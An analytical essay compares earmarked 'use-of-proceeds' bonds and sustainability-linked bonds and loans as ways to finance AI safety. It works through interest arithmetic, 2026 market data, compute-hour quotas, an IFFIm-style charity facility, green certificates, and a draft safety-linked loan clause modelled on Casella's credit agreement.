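# Earmarked bonds and performance-linked debt as models for financing AI safety

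## How earmarked debt and performance-linked debt work

Earmarked debt and performance-linked debt both tie borrowing to a public purpose. With earmarked debt, which bankers call "use-of-proceeds" debt, the borrower may spend the money only on purposes listed in the contract. The main example is the green bond, which pays for environmental projects. With performance-linked debt, the borrower may spend the money on anything, but the interest rate changes with a measure of the whole company's performance, such as its carbon emissions.

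Companies and governments use both kinds of debt mainly for environmental and social aims. Either could in principle serve AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The borrower would be a developer, a company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable ones). It isn't obvious which would do more good, because earmarked debt funds safety research without affecting the rest of the company, while a performance-linked interest rate puts some pressure on the whole company but doesn't set money aside for research.

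### Bonds, revolving loans and basis points

A bond is a loan that the borrower splits into pieces and sells to investors, who can resell them. The borrower (the "issuer") receives a sum now, pays interest on fixed dates and repays the sum on a set day, the maturity date. The interest rate is called the coupon. Someone who holds $1,000 of a five-year bond with a 5% coupon collects $50 a year for five years and then gets the $1,000 back. On most bonds the coupon stays the same until maturity.

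Companies also borrow from banks, often through a revolving loan. A group of banks commits a maximum amount, and the company can draw on it, repay and draw again until the agreement expires. The interest rate is a reference rate, which follows the market, plus a margin, which compensates the banks for the risk that the company fails to repay. With a reference rate of 4% and a margin of 1.5%, the company pays 5.5% on whatever it has drawn. Performance-linked loans normally change only the margin.

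Lenders measure small changes in interest rates in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, which comes to $100,000 a year on $1 billion of debt.

Debt contracts also contain covenants, which are promises the lender can enforce, and events of default, which are breaches that let the lender demand early repayment. The parties can choose whether breaking a promise about safety counts as an event of default.

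### A green bond, step by step

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for firms that issue, sell and buy bonds, publishes the voluntary guidelines that largely determine what the green label means. Its *Green Bond Principles* (2025) define a green bond as any bond whose proceeds, "or an equivalent amount", go exclusively to eligible green projects.

The issuer starts by describing those projects in the bond's legal documents. ICMA's indicative list includes renewable energy, clean transport, biodiversity and green buildings, along with supporting expenditure such as research and development. An issuer may also use the money to refinance work it has already paid for. ICMA asks it to estimate how much of the bond will go to refinancing and, where relevant, how far back the refinanced spending goes. So a company can sell a green bond this year to refinance a wind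 farm it finished last year. Judging how much new activity these bonds cause therefore takes evidence beyond the label.

The issuer then selects the projects. It explains to investors what its environmental objectives are, how it decides whether a project qualifies, and how it handles any social or environmental damage a project might do. Bondholders do not vote on individual projects.

The issuer must then credit the net proceeds, or an equal amount, to a sub-account or track them in some other formal way, and lower the balance as it assigns money to projects. Suppose a developer raised $1 billion for safety work and assigned $300 million in the first year. Its ledger would show $700 million outstanding, and it would tell investors how it was holding that balance, perhaps in short-term government debt. Because the terms allow "an equivalent amount", the issuer doesn't have to trace individual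 dollars, but its ledger has to match the sums it assigns.

Finally, the issuer reports on the spending. Every year until it has assigned all the money, it publishes a list of projects with the amount and expected impact of each. If confidentiality or competition prevents this, ICMA accepts totals by category. AI developers guard their research closely, so a safety bond's reports might well give only the total for each research area.

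ICMA recommends that an outside reviewer confirm before the sale that the bond fits the guidelines, and that an auditor or other third party verify the tracking of the proceeds afterwards. It does not require either check. The guidelines create no legal rights, so what a bondholder can do about misspent money depends on the contract.

The label does not affect who repays the debt. ICMA's standard type of green bond is unsecured debt with full recourse to the issuer, which means that investors have a claim on the company as a whole and not on any particular asset. If the bond funds a wind farm, repayment depends on whether the company can pay its debts, however well or badly the wind farm does, and in a bankruptcy the investors rank with the other unsecured creditors. ICMA also recognises project bonds, where investors bear the risk of the project directly, and revenue bonds, which the issuer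 repays from a pledged stream of income. Safety research brings in little income of its own, so a safety bond would most naturally take the standard form. Repayment would then depend on the developer's business and hardly at all on whether the research succeeded.

### A sustainability-linked bond or loan, step by step

A sustainability-linked bond normally funds the issuer's general purposes rather than a list of projects. Under ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024), its defining feature is that its terms can change depending on whether the issuer meets a goal by a set date.

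The issuer first picks a performance indicator, the quantity that the interest rate will depend on. ICMA says the indicator should matter to the company's core business and be within management's control. The issuer must be able to measure it by a consistent method, an outsider must be able to verify it, and there should be an external benchmark for comparison. If the company has not published the figure before, ICMA asks for at least three years of verified past values where possible, because investors need a history to tell an ambitious goal from an easy one.

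The target is the value that the indicator must reach. It should go beyond "business as usual", and the issuer must set it by the day it sells the bond. The Italian utility Enel, which sold the first bond of this kind in 2019, promised to raise renewables to at least 55% of its generating capacity.

On the target observation date, the issuer measures its result against the target, and an independent reviewer, such as an auditor or a specialist consultancy, verifies it. Missing the target is a "trigger event", which raises the coupon from a date set in the contract. This increase is called the step-up. Enel's was 25 basis points, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Sustainability Linked Bonds making sense of SLBs KPIs and SPTs* (2020), and 25 has since become the usual figure. ICMA asks only that the change be "commensurate and meaningful" relative to the bond's original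 terms. A few bonds also cut the coupon if the issuer meets the target.

The contract should also explain what happens if nobody can calculate the result. ICMA lets issuers include exceptions for large mergers and for drastic changes in regulation or technology, since these events may justify restating the target. Such a clause is routine in a steel company's bond, but it could be the most important one in an AI developer's, because the developer's business is to produce drastic changes in technology.

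Verification is stricter for performance-linked bonds than for green bonds because the verified result determines how much investors receive. ICMA recommends an audit of how a green bond's issuer has spent the money, but it treats yearly outside verification of a linked bond's result as necessary.

Sustainability-linked loans follow a similar pattern, with some differences. The *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), published by the Loan Market Association (LMA), a trade body for bank lending, call for the borrower and lenders to agree a target for each year of the loan unless they have a strong reason not to. The margin often falls when the borrower meets the target and rises when it misses, sometimes with a band in between where it stays the same. Targets must go beyond what regulation requires, so an AI developer could not earn a discount just by obeying the law. The LMA wants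 borrowers to publish their results but allows them to report privately to the lenders instead. A safety-linked loan could therefore run for years without the public learning what the target was or whether the developer met it.

### The same billion dollars in both forms

A developer that sells a $1 billion five-year bond at 5% owes $50 million a year in interest, or $250 million in total, and repays the $1 billion when the bond matures.

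If the bond is earmarked for safety research, the developer pays $50 million a year regardless of what the research produces. If the bond is performance-linked with a step-up of 25 basis points, a missed target adds $2.5 million a year for as long as the higher rate applies. The table assumes that the observation date falls at the end of year three.

| | Earmarked bond | Linked bond, target met | Linked bond, target missed |
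|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted spending | Listed safety work only | Anything | Anything |
| Interest in each of years 1–3 | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Interest in each of years 4–5 | $50 million | $50 million | $52.5 million |
| Total interest | $250 million | $250 million | $255 million |

Missing the target costs the developer $5 million over the life of the bond, which adds 2% to its total interest. Discounted at 5% to the day of the sale, the penalty is worth about $4 million. A developer that considered only its interest bill would spend up to that much on meeting the target. The total penalty depends on the observation date as well as the rate increase. An observation at the end of year one would double it to $10 million, and one at the end of year four would halve it.

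The sums have been even smaller for loans. Clifford Chance reported in 2020 that margin changes of 2.5 to 3 basis points were common for borrowers with strong credit ratings, though some were larger. On a fully drawn $1 billion loan, that is $250,000 to $300,000 a year. These figures are six years old, and lenders can agree to larger changes.

### The two markets in 2026

By mid-2026, green bonds dominated the market for sustainability-labeled debt, and linked debt had shrunk to a very small share of it. The World Bank's quarterly *Labeled Sustainable Bonds* (2026) put worldwide sales of bonds with a sustainability label at $280 billion in the second quarter, with green bonds making up 69%. Sales of sustainability-linked bonds were 65.6% lower than a year earlier.

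Other trackers show much the same pattern. ESG Today's *Green Bond Issuance Hits New Record in Q2 2026* cites figures from the rating agency Moody's showing a quarterly record of $193 billion for green bonds and about $3 billion for linked bonds, which were at that level for the fourth quarter in a row. ICMA's *Quarterly Report Q3 2026* (2026) counts $306 billion in green bonds from January to 8 June and nearly $8 billion in linked bonds, around 1% of the total.

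Estimates differ on whether green bonds are still growing. The World Bank reports a 5.5% fall from the second quarter of 2025, Moody's reports a 2% rise, and ICMA reports a 15% rise for the year to date. Suarez (2026), in the Association for Financial Markets in Europe's *ESG Finance Report Q2 2026*, reports a 29% rise for Europe alone. Both ICMA and Suarez report a fall in linked bonds, by half in ICMA's count and by 71% in Suarez's count for Europe.

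Linked loans are a larger market than linked bonds, and they have fallen too. According to *Global sustainable finance 2026* (2026), by the Dutch bank ING, the two together came to just over $60 billion in the first half of 2026, 54% less than in the first half of 2025. Their combined share of all sustainable debt fell from 35% in 2022 to just over 10% in 2025 and 7% in the first half of 2026, though ING expects it to end the year back above 10%.

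ING attributes the decline to companies with green investments increasingly choosing green instruments. It adds that the databases probably miss some private loans, so the true volume is higher than recorded. Missing loans can't explain much of the decline, because public bonds, which are hard to overlook, have fallen even faster. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports in *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* that the market had setbacks in 2025, and it expects issuers to set more realistic targets after missing a string of them. In one sense the instrument works as designed when a borrower misses a target, because the borrower pays a penalty. But a public miss is embarrassing, and a company that fears one can choose an easier target or sell a different kind of bond.

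Little of this applies directly to AI safety. A utility planning a solar farm has an obvious green project, which may be most of the reason it prefers a green bond. Issuers don't seem to choose the label to borrow more cheaply. ING currently sees no price advantage for green debt in Europe, and Suarez put the "ESG premium" there at 0.44 basis points at the end of June 2026. On the developer's $1 billion bond, that would be worth $44,000 a year.

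### Whether any AI safety debt exists

AI already features in this market because of its electricity use. ING expects the rush to build data centres to drive sustainable borrowing for energy efficiency and cleaner power. AI safety has no label of its own. The World Bank's catalogue, with data to June 2026, covers green, social, sustainability, sustainability-linked and transition bonds, and subcategories such as blue bonds (for oceans and water) and gender bonds.

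A lender could have put a safety condition into a developer's loan without a label, in a private agreement that no database records. A developer could also try to use an existing label. The World Bank defines social bonds by their positive social impact, and an outside reviewer might accept safety research as meeting that definition. ICMA's guidelines for linked bonds cover governance goals as well as environmental ones, so a bond could use an indicator of how a developer manages the risks of its models.

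### The two versions for an AI developer

In the earmarked version, a developer borrows $1 billion and promises to spend that amount on a published list of safety work. The list might include research on how models reach their outputs, tests for dangerous capabilities, or grants to outside researchers. The developer tracks the money, reports each year on how it was spent, and pays the same interest whatever the research finds. The contract does not restrict the developer's other spending, so the company could build and release its models as planned.

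In the performance-linked version, the developer borrows the same $1 billion and may spend all of it on chips. It agrees to a company-wide safety target, such as a maximum number of serious incidents or a minimum score in an independent assessment. An outside reviewer checks the result on the observation date, and the interest rate rises if the developer missed the target. The developer decides how to reach the target, and it may decide to pay an extra $2.5 million a year in interest if that costs less than trying to reach it.

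## The case for earmarking borrowed money for safety work

An earmarked bond does not let the developer pay a penalty instead of doing the work. If the contract commits $1 billion to safety research, the developer's accounts must show $1 billion spent on it, and an auditor can check the payments.

Much of the argument for earmarking rests on auditors' ability to check how the money was spent. An auditor can establish that a company hired forty researchers, paid their salaries and gave them computing time, but nobody has an equally settled way to establish that the company's next model is safe.

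Safety research also needs money early, before it has results to show. Borrowing is the usual way to spend early, and an earmarked bond supplies the money at the start. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among safety research, customers and research that makes models more capable. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to about 15% and holding it there cuts the risk to 58%. Starting with more than a third and then tapering cuts it to 51%, with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. The percentages follow from assumed risks and aren't forecasts, but the advantage of spending early also appears when Gan assumes a 25% risk.

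An earmarked bond would also make a safety commitment harder to abandon quietly than a statement of intent, because investors would receive a published account of the money each year. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to alignment research in 2023, but the pledge was not part of a contract with lenders.

Earmarked bonds would also give investors who care about safety a specific product to buy. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) calculates that 1% of the assets held by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds would come to about $330 billion, and compares this with the $46 million the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. The comparison is too favorable to bonds, as the paper partly concedes, because bondholders, unlike grantmakers, expect their money back.

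### Writing the list of eligible work

The contract would need a list of eligible work, and existing lists could serve as models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has proposed a tax credit for safety and security research that covers eight areas. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes 21 areas of technical safety research and expects to fund some work outside them. A bond needs a tighter list than a grantmaker does, because bondholders can't judge each project. The table shows how a contract might define four categories.

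| Category | Eligible | Excluded | What the auditor would inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models reach their outputs) | Methods for tracing a model's internal computation | Work done mainly to make a product faster or cheaper | Staff time, computing logs, research papers |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities, fees for outside testers | Tests of product quality | Test reports, testers' contracts |
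| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Protection against theft by outsiders or staff | Ordinary office IT | Invoices, results of trial break-ins |
| Outside grants | Cash, computing time or model access for universities and nonprofits | Research that the developer can stop others from publishing | Grant agreements, payment records |

The contract should exclude training runs for new flagship models. Otherwise, a developer could argue that its next model will be safer than the last and charge the whole training bill to the bond. The contract should also exclude work the law already requires and work the developer finished before selling the bond. The green bond guidelines allow refinancing, but a safety bond that did so could spend all its proceeds on finished work.

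The developer could keep the money in a sub-account on its own books, as green bond issuers do, or transfer it to a subsidiary with separate accounts. Developers already seem comfortable with subsidiaries for public purposes. Anthropic, for example, plans to put 5% of its shares into a wholly owned company that will make donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. But a parent controls a company it wholly owns, so a safety subsidiary would need some independent directors, and the contract should bar it from lending the money back to the parent.

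The yearly allocation report should name the grant recipients and list the resulting work. An accounting firm can verify the payments but probably can't tell whether a given experiment was interpretability research, so the auditor would need technical help. Outside verification should be compulsory, though the current green bond guidelines don't require it.

A subsidiary creates a new difficulty because it would probably buy its computing time from the parent, which would set the price. If the parent doubled the price, the subsidiary would still record $1 billion of safety spending, but its researchers would get half as much computing.

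### Earmarking computing time

Specifying the quantity of computing time in the contract removes that difficulty. Safety teams also compete for computing time inside a developer because, as Gan describes it, safety research, customers and capability research all draw on the same chips. Anthropic, in a filing for its planned share sale that Gan quotes, calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In a company like that, a safety team with a large cash budget may still have to wait for chips.

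Developers' accounts don't show outsiders how much computing safety research receives. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. Research, model development, internal use and free users made up the rest, with no separate figure for safety.

The unit for a quota would be the accelerator-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, $1 billion buys 400 million accelerator-hours, enough to run about 15,000 chips day and night for three years. An illustrative clause:

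> Within 36 months of the issue date, the Issuer shall supply at least 400 million Reference Accelerator-Hours to Eligible Safety Work, including at least 200 million in the first 12 months. In each quarter, Eligible Safety Work shall receive at least 5% of the Issuer's total computing capacity.

"Reference" means that the contract names one chip as the standard and converts hours on other chips by speed, so an hour on a chip twice as fast counts as two hours. Without the conversion, a developer could meet the quota with its oldest hardware. The 12-month minimum gets the work done sooner. The contract should also bar the developer from interrupting safety jobs to free chips for a product launch.

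Because the 5% minimum is a percentage of computing capacity, it grows with the developer. In Gan's scenario, capacity doubles every six months, so a fixed quota equal to 5% of capacity on the issue date would fall to 2.5% after six months and less than 0.1% after three years. But a percentage could oblige the developer to spend far more on safety than it borrowed, so a developer would probably demand a cap.

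To check the quota, the auditor would need the logs for every chip, including those that safety teams never use. The software that schedules jobs on the chips can label each hour with a single purpose. The auditor would compare the total hours with the number of chips installed, the bills from cloud providers and perhaps the electricity consumption. If the developer counted any hour twice, the totals would disagree. The auditor would then pick a sample of safety jobs, read the code and interview the people who ran them.

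Deciding whether those jobs really were safety research is harder, but *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a way to avoid most of that judgment. It proposes that the US government require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety, starting at around 5% and later rising to perhaps 25%, and to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing time to safety nonprofits.

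The proposal concerns regulation, but a bond contract could use the same rule. AI Futures Project acknowledges that publication may lead developers to keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less informative about the newest models. It proposes exempting some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and letting auditors with full access decide on further exemption requests.

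A quota doesn't determine whether the chips come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's main case, taking them from customers is cheaper as long as customers can use the chips that capability research frees once it is finished. For a company that devotes as small a share of its computing to paying customers as Anthropic's filing implies, taking them from capability research is cheaper and also slows the arrival of more powerful models. A developer that issues a bond could instead use the proceeds to rent extra chips if any are available, but in a shortage it would be outbidding somebody else.

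The quota could also depend on events. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a set risk threshold, policy should reward companies for moving resources into safety work or serving users. A bond could likewise start with a low quota and raise it when the developer reaches a stated capability.

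### When the borrower is a charity

All of these designs leave the developer in control of the research. A charity or public body could instead borrow the money and give it to independent researchers. The closest precedent is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity that has sold "vaccine bonds" since 2006.

Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay IFFIm over many years. IFFIm sells bonds backed by those pledges and uses the proceeds to fund Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccination in poorer countries. It repays the bondholders as the governments' payments arrive. IFFIm (2026) counts 11 donor governments, about $9.7 billion in pledges payable through 2037, and $11.3 billion raised from bonds. By the end of 2025 it had passed about $6.6 billion to Gavi, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*. IFFIm has raised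 more than it has passed on because some of the money repays old bonds, pays interest and maintains a reserve equal to a year of debt payments.

Borrowing makes money available sooner. As a longtime champion of IFFIm told its anniversary newsletter (2026), "We had the pledges. But the children couldn't wait 10 years." If governments pledged $100 million a year for ten years to AI safety, a facility could immediately raise about $770 million against those pledges at a 5% interest rate. A reserve like IFFIm's would hold back roughly $100 million of that until the end. The other $230 million in pledges would go to interest, which is a high price unless the research is worth much more now than in ten years. Gan's result on early spending and the speed at which AI models are changing both suggest it could be.

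Very little of this requires a large institution. IFFIm has no employees. The World Bank manages its money, Gavi handles its administration, and Deloitte audits it. Its borrowing has cost 10 basis points a year more than its donor governments' borrowing, or $1 million a year on $1 billion.

Most of IFFIm's money buys vaccines that already work, which makes it an imperfect model for funding research. But it has also put $316 million into late-stage research through a partnership that develops vaccines against new diseases. When the COVID-19 vaccine programme COVAX closed with $480 million unspent, IFFIm, Gavi and the donors agreed to move the money to other uses. An AI safety facility would also need to be able to redirect money, because a research area that looks important when the bonds are sold could be obsolete two years later.

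The weakness of this model is that it depends on donors. According to IFFIm, Gavi hoped to raise between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion in new pledges through the facility for 2026–2030, but the trustees report $767 million from the June 2025 pledging summit. The United States, which had been a large donor to Gavi but isn't one to IFFIm, withdrew its support at the summit. GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* reports that the facility is now reviewing its future.

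AI safety has some possible donors. Canada and Germany have given C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to build safer AI systems, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which pools over £15 million from governments, companies and charities for outside research, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A body like the Alignment Project could choose what to fund, as Gavi does for vaccines.

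Foundations and founders tied to the developers have promised larger sums. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their shares. Lenders would value these promises less than a government's signed commitment, since a promise to donate shares may not be enforceable and the shares could fall sharply. A safety charity that borrowed against them would also have a financial interest in the developer's success, which would make it awkward for the charity to criticize the developer.

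### Debt that future generations repay

A short thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, takes the idea further. It is titled *Is there anything like “green bonds” for x-risk mitigation?*, where "x-risk" means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The questioner had been reading a proposal by the philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley for a World Climate Bank, which would borrow to cut emissions and leave future generations, the main beneficiaries, to repay. The questioner asked whether something similar could pay for other work that protects people in the far future, setting aside the risk that the debt might not be repaid.

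The only reply quotes Broome and Foley on that risk. They note that few governments could borrow on reasonable terms for so long, and propose repaying the bonds from a global carbon tax or a share of national revenues. To keep countries from leaving, they would make membership a condition of joining bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

AI safety has no revenue source as obvious as a carbon tax. The nearest equivalent may be a tax on AI chips. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether such a tax should fund safety research. A tax would make the bonds much easier to sell, though a government that had passed one could also fund the research directly.

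### Selling the safety label separately

Issuing bonds with special labels splits a company's borrowing into smaller issues, which makes each one harder to trade. Bongaerts and Schoenmaker (2020), in *Green certificates*, propose that an issuer sell one large ordinary bond and, separately, certificates that commit it to spending part of the proceeds on green projects. The bondholder receives the interest and the repayment. The certificate holder receives no cash but has the sole right to report the stated amount as a green investment.

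In a later model, Bongaerts and Schoenmaker (2022, *The economics of green debt*) derive a cost of buying and reselling a bond of size S equal to μ/(d + S), where μ and d are constants. If d is small, the cost is close to μ/S, so a bond half the size costs twice as much to trade. Suppose a developer splits $10 billion of borrowing into a $1 billion safety bond and a $9 billion ordinary bond. The average cost, weighted by size, is (1 × μ/1 + 9 × μ/9)/10, or 2μ/10, which is double the μ/10 for a single bond. In this approximation, the average cost doubles wherever the developer makes the split.

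With certificates, the developer could sell the full $10 billion as one bond and attach a safety promise to $1 billion of it. A pension fund could buy the certificates without lending to an AI company. A foundation could do the same and, in effect, pay the developer for a promise to do safety work. The certificates' price would reflect what investors thought of the promise, and it might fall if an allocation report turned out to overstate the safety spending.

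That price would probably be low. Bongaerts and Schoenmaker's 2020 survey of the evidence found that investors accepted about 5 basis points less interest on green bonds, and that issuing and reporting costs were about the same size. On $1 billion of certificates, 5 basis points is $500,000 a year, or about $2.2 million up front for five years. At the 0.44 basis points recently measured in Europe, the up-front amount would be less than $200,000. ARI's tax credit would pay 25% of qualifying spending, so if it had no cap, $1 billion of qualifying research would earn $250 million.

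Investors told Bongaerts and Schoenmaker that they disliked certificates because a visible price would show how much return buyers give up, while sellers of green bonds often claim that buyers give up none. In Bongaerts and Schoenmaker's model, certificates can also do harm, because cheaper borrowing helps the issuer's polluting projects as well as its green ones. Similarly, an AI developer that could borrow $10 billion at a lower interest rate would have more money for larger models as well as for safety research.

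### Two assumptions

The case for earmarking depends on the borrowed money paying for safety work that would not otherwise have happened. A developer that already planned to spend $1 billion on safety could assign the bond to that work and spend the freed cash on chips. A foundation that bought its certificates would then have paid for no additional safety work. A contract could require total safety spending to rise by the amount borrowed, but someone would have to establish what the developer would have spent anyway. A charity that funds only independent research avoids the risk of a developer shifting its own safety budget, although the charity's donors might still cut their other grants.

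The case also assumes that an auditor can tell safety work from other work. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. A technique for finding out why a model fails, for example, can also help its developer build a stronger one. The distinction matters in Gan's tests of rules that a regulator must set before knowing the effects of safety research. In one main case, the worst rule-making error leaves the risk of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Learning whether safety work also advances capability removes that loss, while learning whether the work is unproductive doesn't reduce it. *AI Governance through Markets* warns of "safety washing", the AI counterpart of companies exaggerating their environmental record. The worry applies to honest developers as well, because researchers can sincerely describe the same project as safety work or as product development.

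## The case for tying interest to a developer's overall safety record

A lender that ties its interest rate to a developer's overall safety record doesn't have to separate safety research from product development. It also doesn't need to know what the developer would have spent on safety without the loan, since none of the money is earmarked for safety.

### Safety decisions that cost sales

Much of a developer's safety depends on its conduct. A company can hold back a model until it has finished testing, limit which employees may use its most powerful systems, report accidents promptly, or turn away a customer who seems likely to misuse the product. These decisions can be expensive, but the cost is mostly lost sales and slower work, which gives an earmarked bond nothing to pay for. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week, and its developer postpones the release by four weeks to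 fix a problem found in testing. The delay costs $200 million in revenue, none of which would be recorded as spending under the bond.

An earmarked bond could pay for safety tests, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to act on the results. A company could run thorough tests with borrowed money, learn that its model helps amateurs carry out cyberattacks, and release it on schedule anyway. The bond's auditor would still find that every dollar was properly spent. If the interest rate rose whenever the developer released a model that had failed its tests, the release would at least cost the company money.

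A company-wide measure also keeps a developer from being judged by one good project. A developer can publish excellent interpretability research and still deploy its models recklessly. If it funded that research with a safety bond, it could point to the bond whenever someone questioned its releases.

For this to work, the measure has to cover the whole company. Chambers' *Model Provisions for Sustainability Linked Loans*, a guide to the standard loan terms, notes that the parties can set indicators and targets at the level of any entity in a corporate group. The contract therefore has to rule out a measure that covers only a well-run research subsidiary, and stop the developer from moving its riskiest work into a joint venture outside the measured group.

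### Leaving the method to the developer

The developer knows more than its lenders about where its safety problems lie, and so about the cheapest way to fix them. Suppose lenders want 40 fewer serious incidents a year, and the developer has three options:

| Option | Yearly cost | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A larger research program | $100 million | 10 |
| Two more weeks of testing before each release | $60 million | 25 |
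| Human approval for riskier actions by AI agents | $5 million | 15 |

A developer with a target of 40 would choose the last two options and spend $65 million. An earmark for research would cost more and prevent a quarter as many incidents. These numbers are invented, but a lender that lists eligible projects has to guess at such figures, while the developer can estimate them from its own records. The developer can also change its approach as its models change, which a fixed list doesn't allow.

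Insurance offers a precedent. *AI Governance through Markets* describes how, when insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs, while others accepted higher deductibles, agreeing to bear more of any loss themselves. Both responses lower the premium, but only the new roof makes the building safer. A developer free to choose its method might similarly look for ways to improve its reported result without becoming safer, so the choice of indicators matters a great deal.

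### A loan priced partly on an accident rate

Some companies already borrow on terms that depend on a company-wide safety record. Casella Waste Systems, an American waste and recycling company, has a bank loan whose interest margin depends partly on its total recordable incident rate, a standard measure of how often workers get hurt. New equipment can reduce injuries, but so can better training and slower collection rounds, and the rate reflects all three.

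Casella Waste Systems' *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the contract, which lets the company borrow up to $1.5 billion at an initial interest margin of 1.925%. The best band of injury results lowers the margin by 2 basis points. Together, the injury rate and the tons of waste reduced, reused or recycled can move the margin by up to 4 basis points in either direction, which would be worth $600,000 a year if Casella borrowed the full amount.

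Each year Casella may send its lenders a certificate with the results and an auditor's report. If it sends none, the margin rises by the full 4 basis points, but the lenders can't call a default. If a certificate contains a material error that made the interest too low, Casella must pay the difference within ten business days of the lenders' demand, unless it made the calculation in good faith from the information reasonably available.

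Two of the terms would be unsuitable for an AI developer. After a large acquisition, Casella can normally leave the acquired business out of its injury rate for 12 months. Under that term, a developer that bought a careless competitor would get a year's exemption for the part of the company that most needed attention. The adjustments also stop after the 2026 results, although the loan runs until September 2029.

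Xylem, a water technology company, signed a credit agreement in 2026 that sets the interest margin by credit rating and adjusts it each year for sustainability results. The chip maker AMD also has a credit agreement with a section on sustainability adjustments, so tying interest to this kind of performance would not be new to lenders in the AI industry.

### A draft clause for an AI developer

The clause below adapts Casella's terms to a $1 billion loan. Its indicators are examples, chosen to show how the clause works.

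> The Margin is 1.50% a year, subject to the changes in this clause. On 31 December each year (the Observation Date), the Borrower shall measure the three Indicators for the whole Group over the previous twelve months. The Lenders shall appoint an independent Checker. The Borrower shall pay its fees and give it access to the Group's records, systems and staff. By 30 April, the Borrower shall publish a Certificate stating the results, together with the Checker's report. Each Indicator that meets its Target lowers the Margin by the amount in the table. Each Indicator in its Failure Range raises the Margin by the same amount. If any Indicator is in its Failure Range, no reduction applies that year. The new Margin applies from the fifth business day after publication until the next Certificate takes effect. Each year's change starts from 1.50%. If the Borrower publishes no Certificate by 30 April,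 the Margin is 1.80% until it does. If an error in a Certificate made the Margin too low, the Borrower shall pay the missing interest within ten business days of a demand. A poor result or a late Certificate is not an Event of Default. "Group" means the Borrower, every company it controls, and every joint venture that trains or runs its models. The Borrower may make its published safety tests stricter but not weaker.

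| Indicator | Target | Failure Range | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released, publicly or within the Group, before passing the Borrower's published safety tests | None | One or more | 10 basis points |
| Serious incidents reported to the Checker within 72 hours of discovery | At least 95% | Below 80% | 5 basis points |
| Accounts with access to the most capable unreleased models whose holders have a documented need for it | At least 98% | Below 90% | 5 basis points |

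If the developer meets all three targets, its margin falls to 1.30%, which saves $2 million a year on a fully drawn loan. If it misses all three, the margin rises to 1.70% and it pays an extra $2 million a year. These sums are small for a large developer, but five times what Casella's terms would imply for a loan of the same size.

Suppose that in one year the developer released no model too early, reported 88% of its incidents on time, and could justify 85% of the accounts. Adding up the three results would take 10 basis points off the margin for the releases and put 5 back on for the accounts, so the developer would receive a $500,000 discount despite failing one indicator. The last sentence of paragraph 5 prevents this by cancelling the reduction, so the margin rises to 1.55% and the developer pays an extra $500,000. Without that sentence, good results on one indicator could hide failures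 on another, which is the problem a company-wide measure was supposed to solve.

Trade bodies have published several other ways to combine indicators. According to Environmental Finance (2023), the LMA's model wording gives the largest discount to a borrower that meets all four of its targets and a smaller one as it meets fewer. The margin rises if the borrower meets none, or in some versions if it meets only one or two. US guidance also allows a separate value for each indicator. JD Supra's *SLLs*, a comparison of the trade bodies' terms, describes examples that use both a target and a minimum threshold for each indicator, with the margin returning to its base level each year. The draft combines separate values with thresholds because a premature release seems worse than a late report.

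The Checker matters more here than in an ordinary linked loan because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Mondaq's *LMA Publishes New Edition of the Sustainability Linked Loan Principles* reports that borrowers must now obtain independent verification of any result that could change their margin. Borrowers often choose the verifier themselves. An earlier Casella agreement, reproduced by the filings site CapEdge, let the company name the auditor if the banks coordinating the sustainability terms found the choice reasonable. The draft lets the lenders choose, because a firm that depends on the developer for future work might hesitate to report a failure.

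Casella's contract charges the same interest for sending no certificate as for the worst possible result, so a developer on those terms could conceal a disastrous year without paying more. Paragraph 7 of the draft instead charges 10 basis points more for sending no certificate than for three published failures. The draft also omits Casella's exception for good-faith errors, because a developer can easily be too optimistic about AI safety while being honest.

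The draft doesn't cover whether a developer refuses dangerous customers, because a checker can't easily count the customers it should have refused. The draft also responds slowly. If a developer released a model prematurely in January 2027, the margin might not rise until May 2028, by which time the company could have replaced the model several times. Checks every six months would shorten the delay but cost more.

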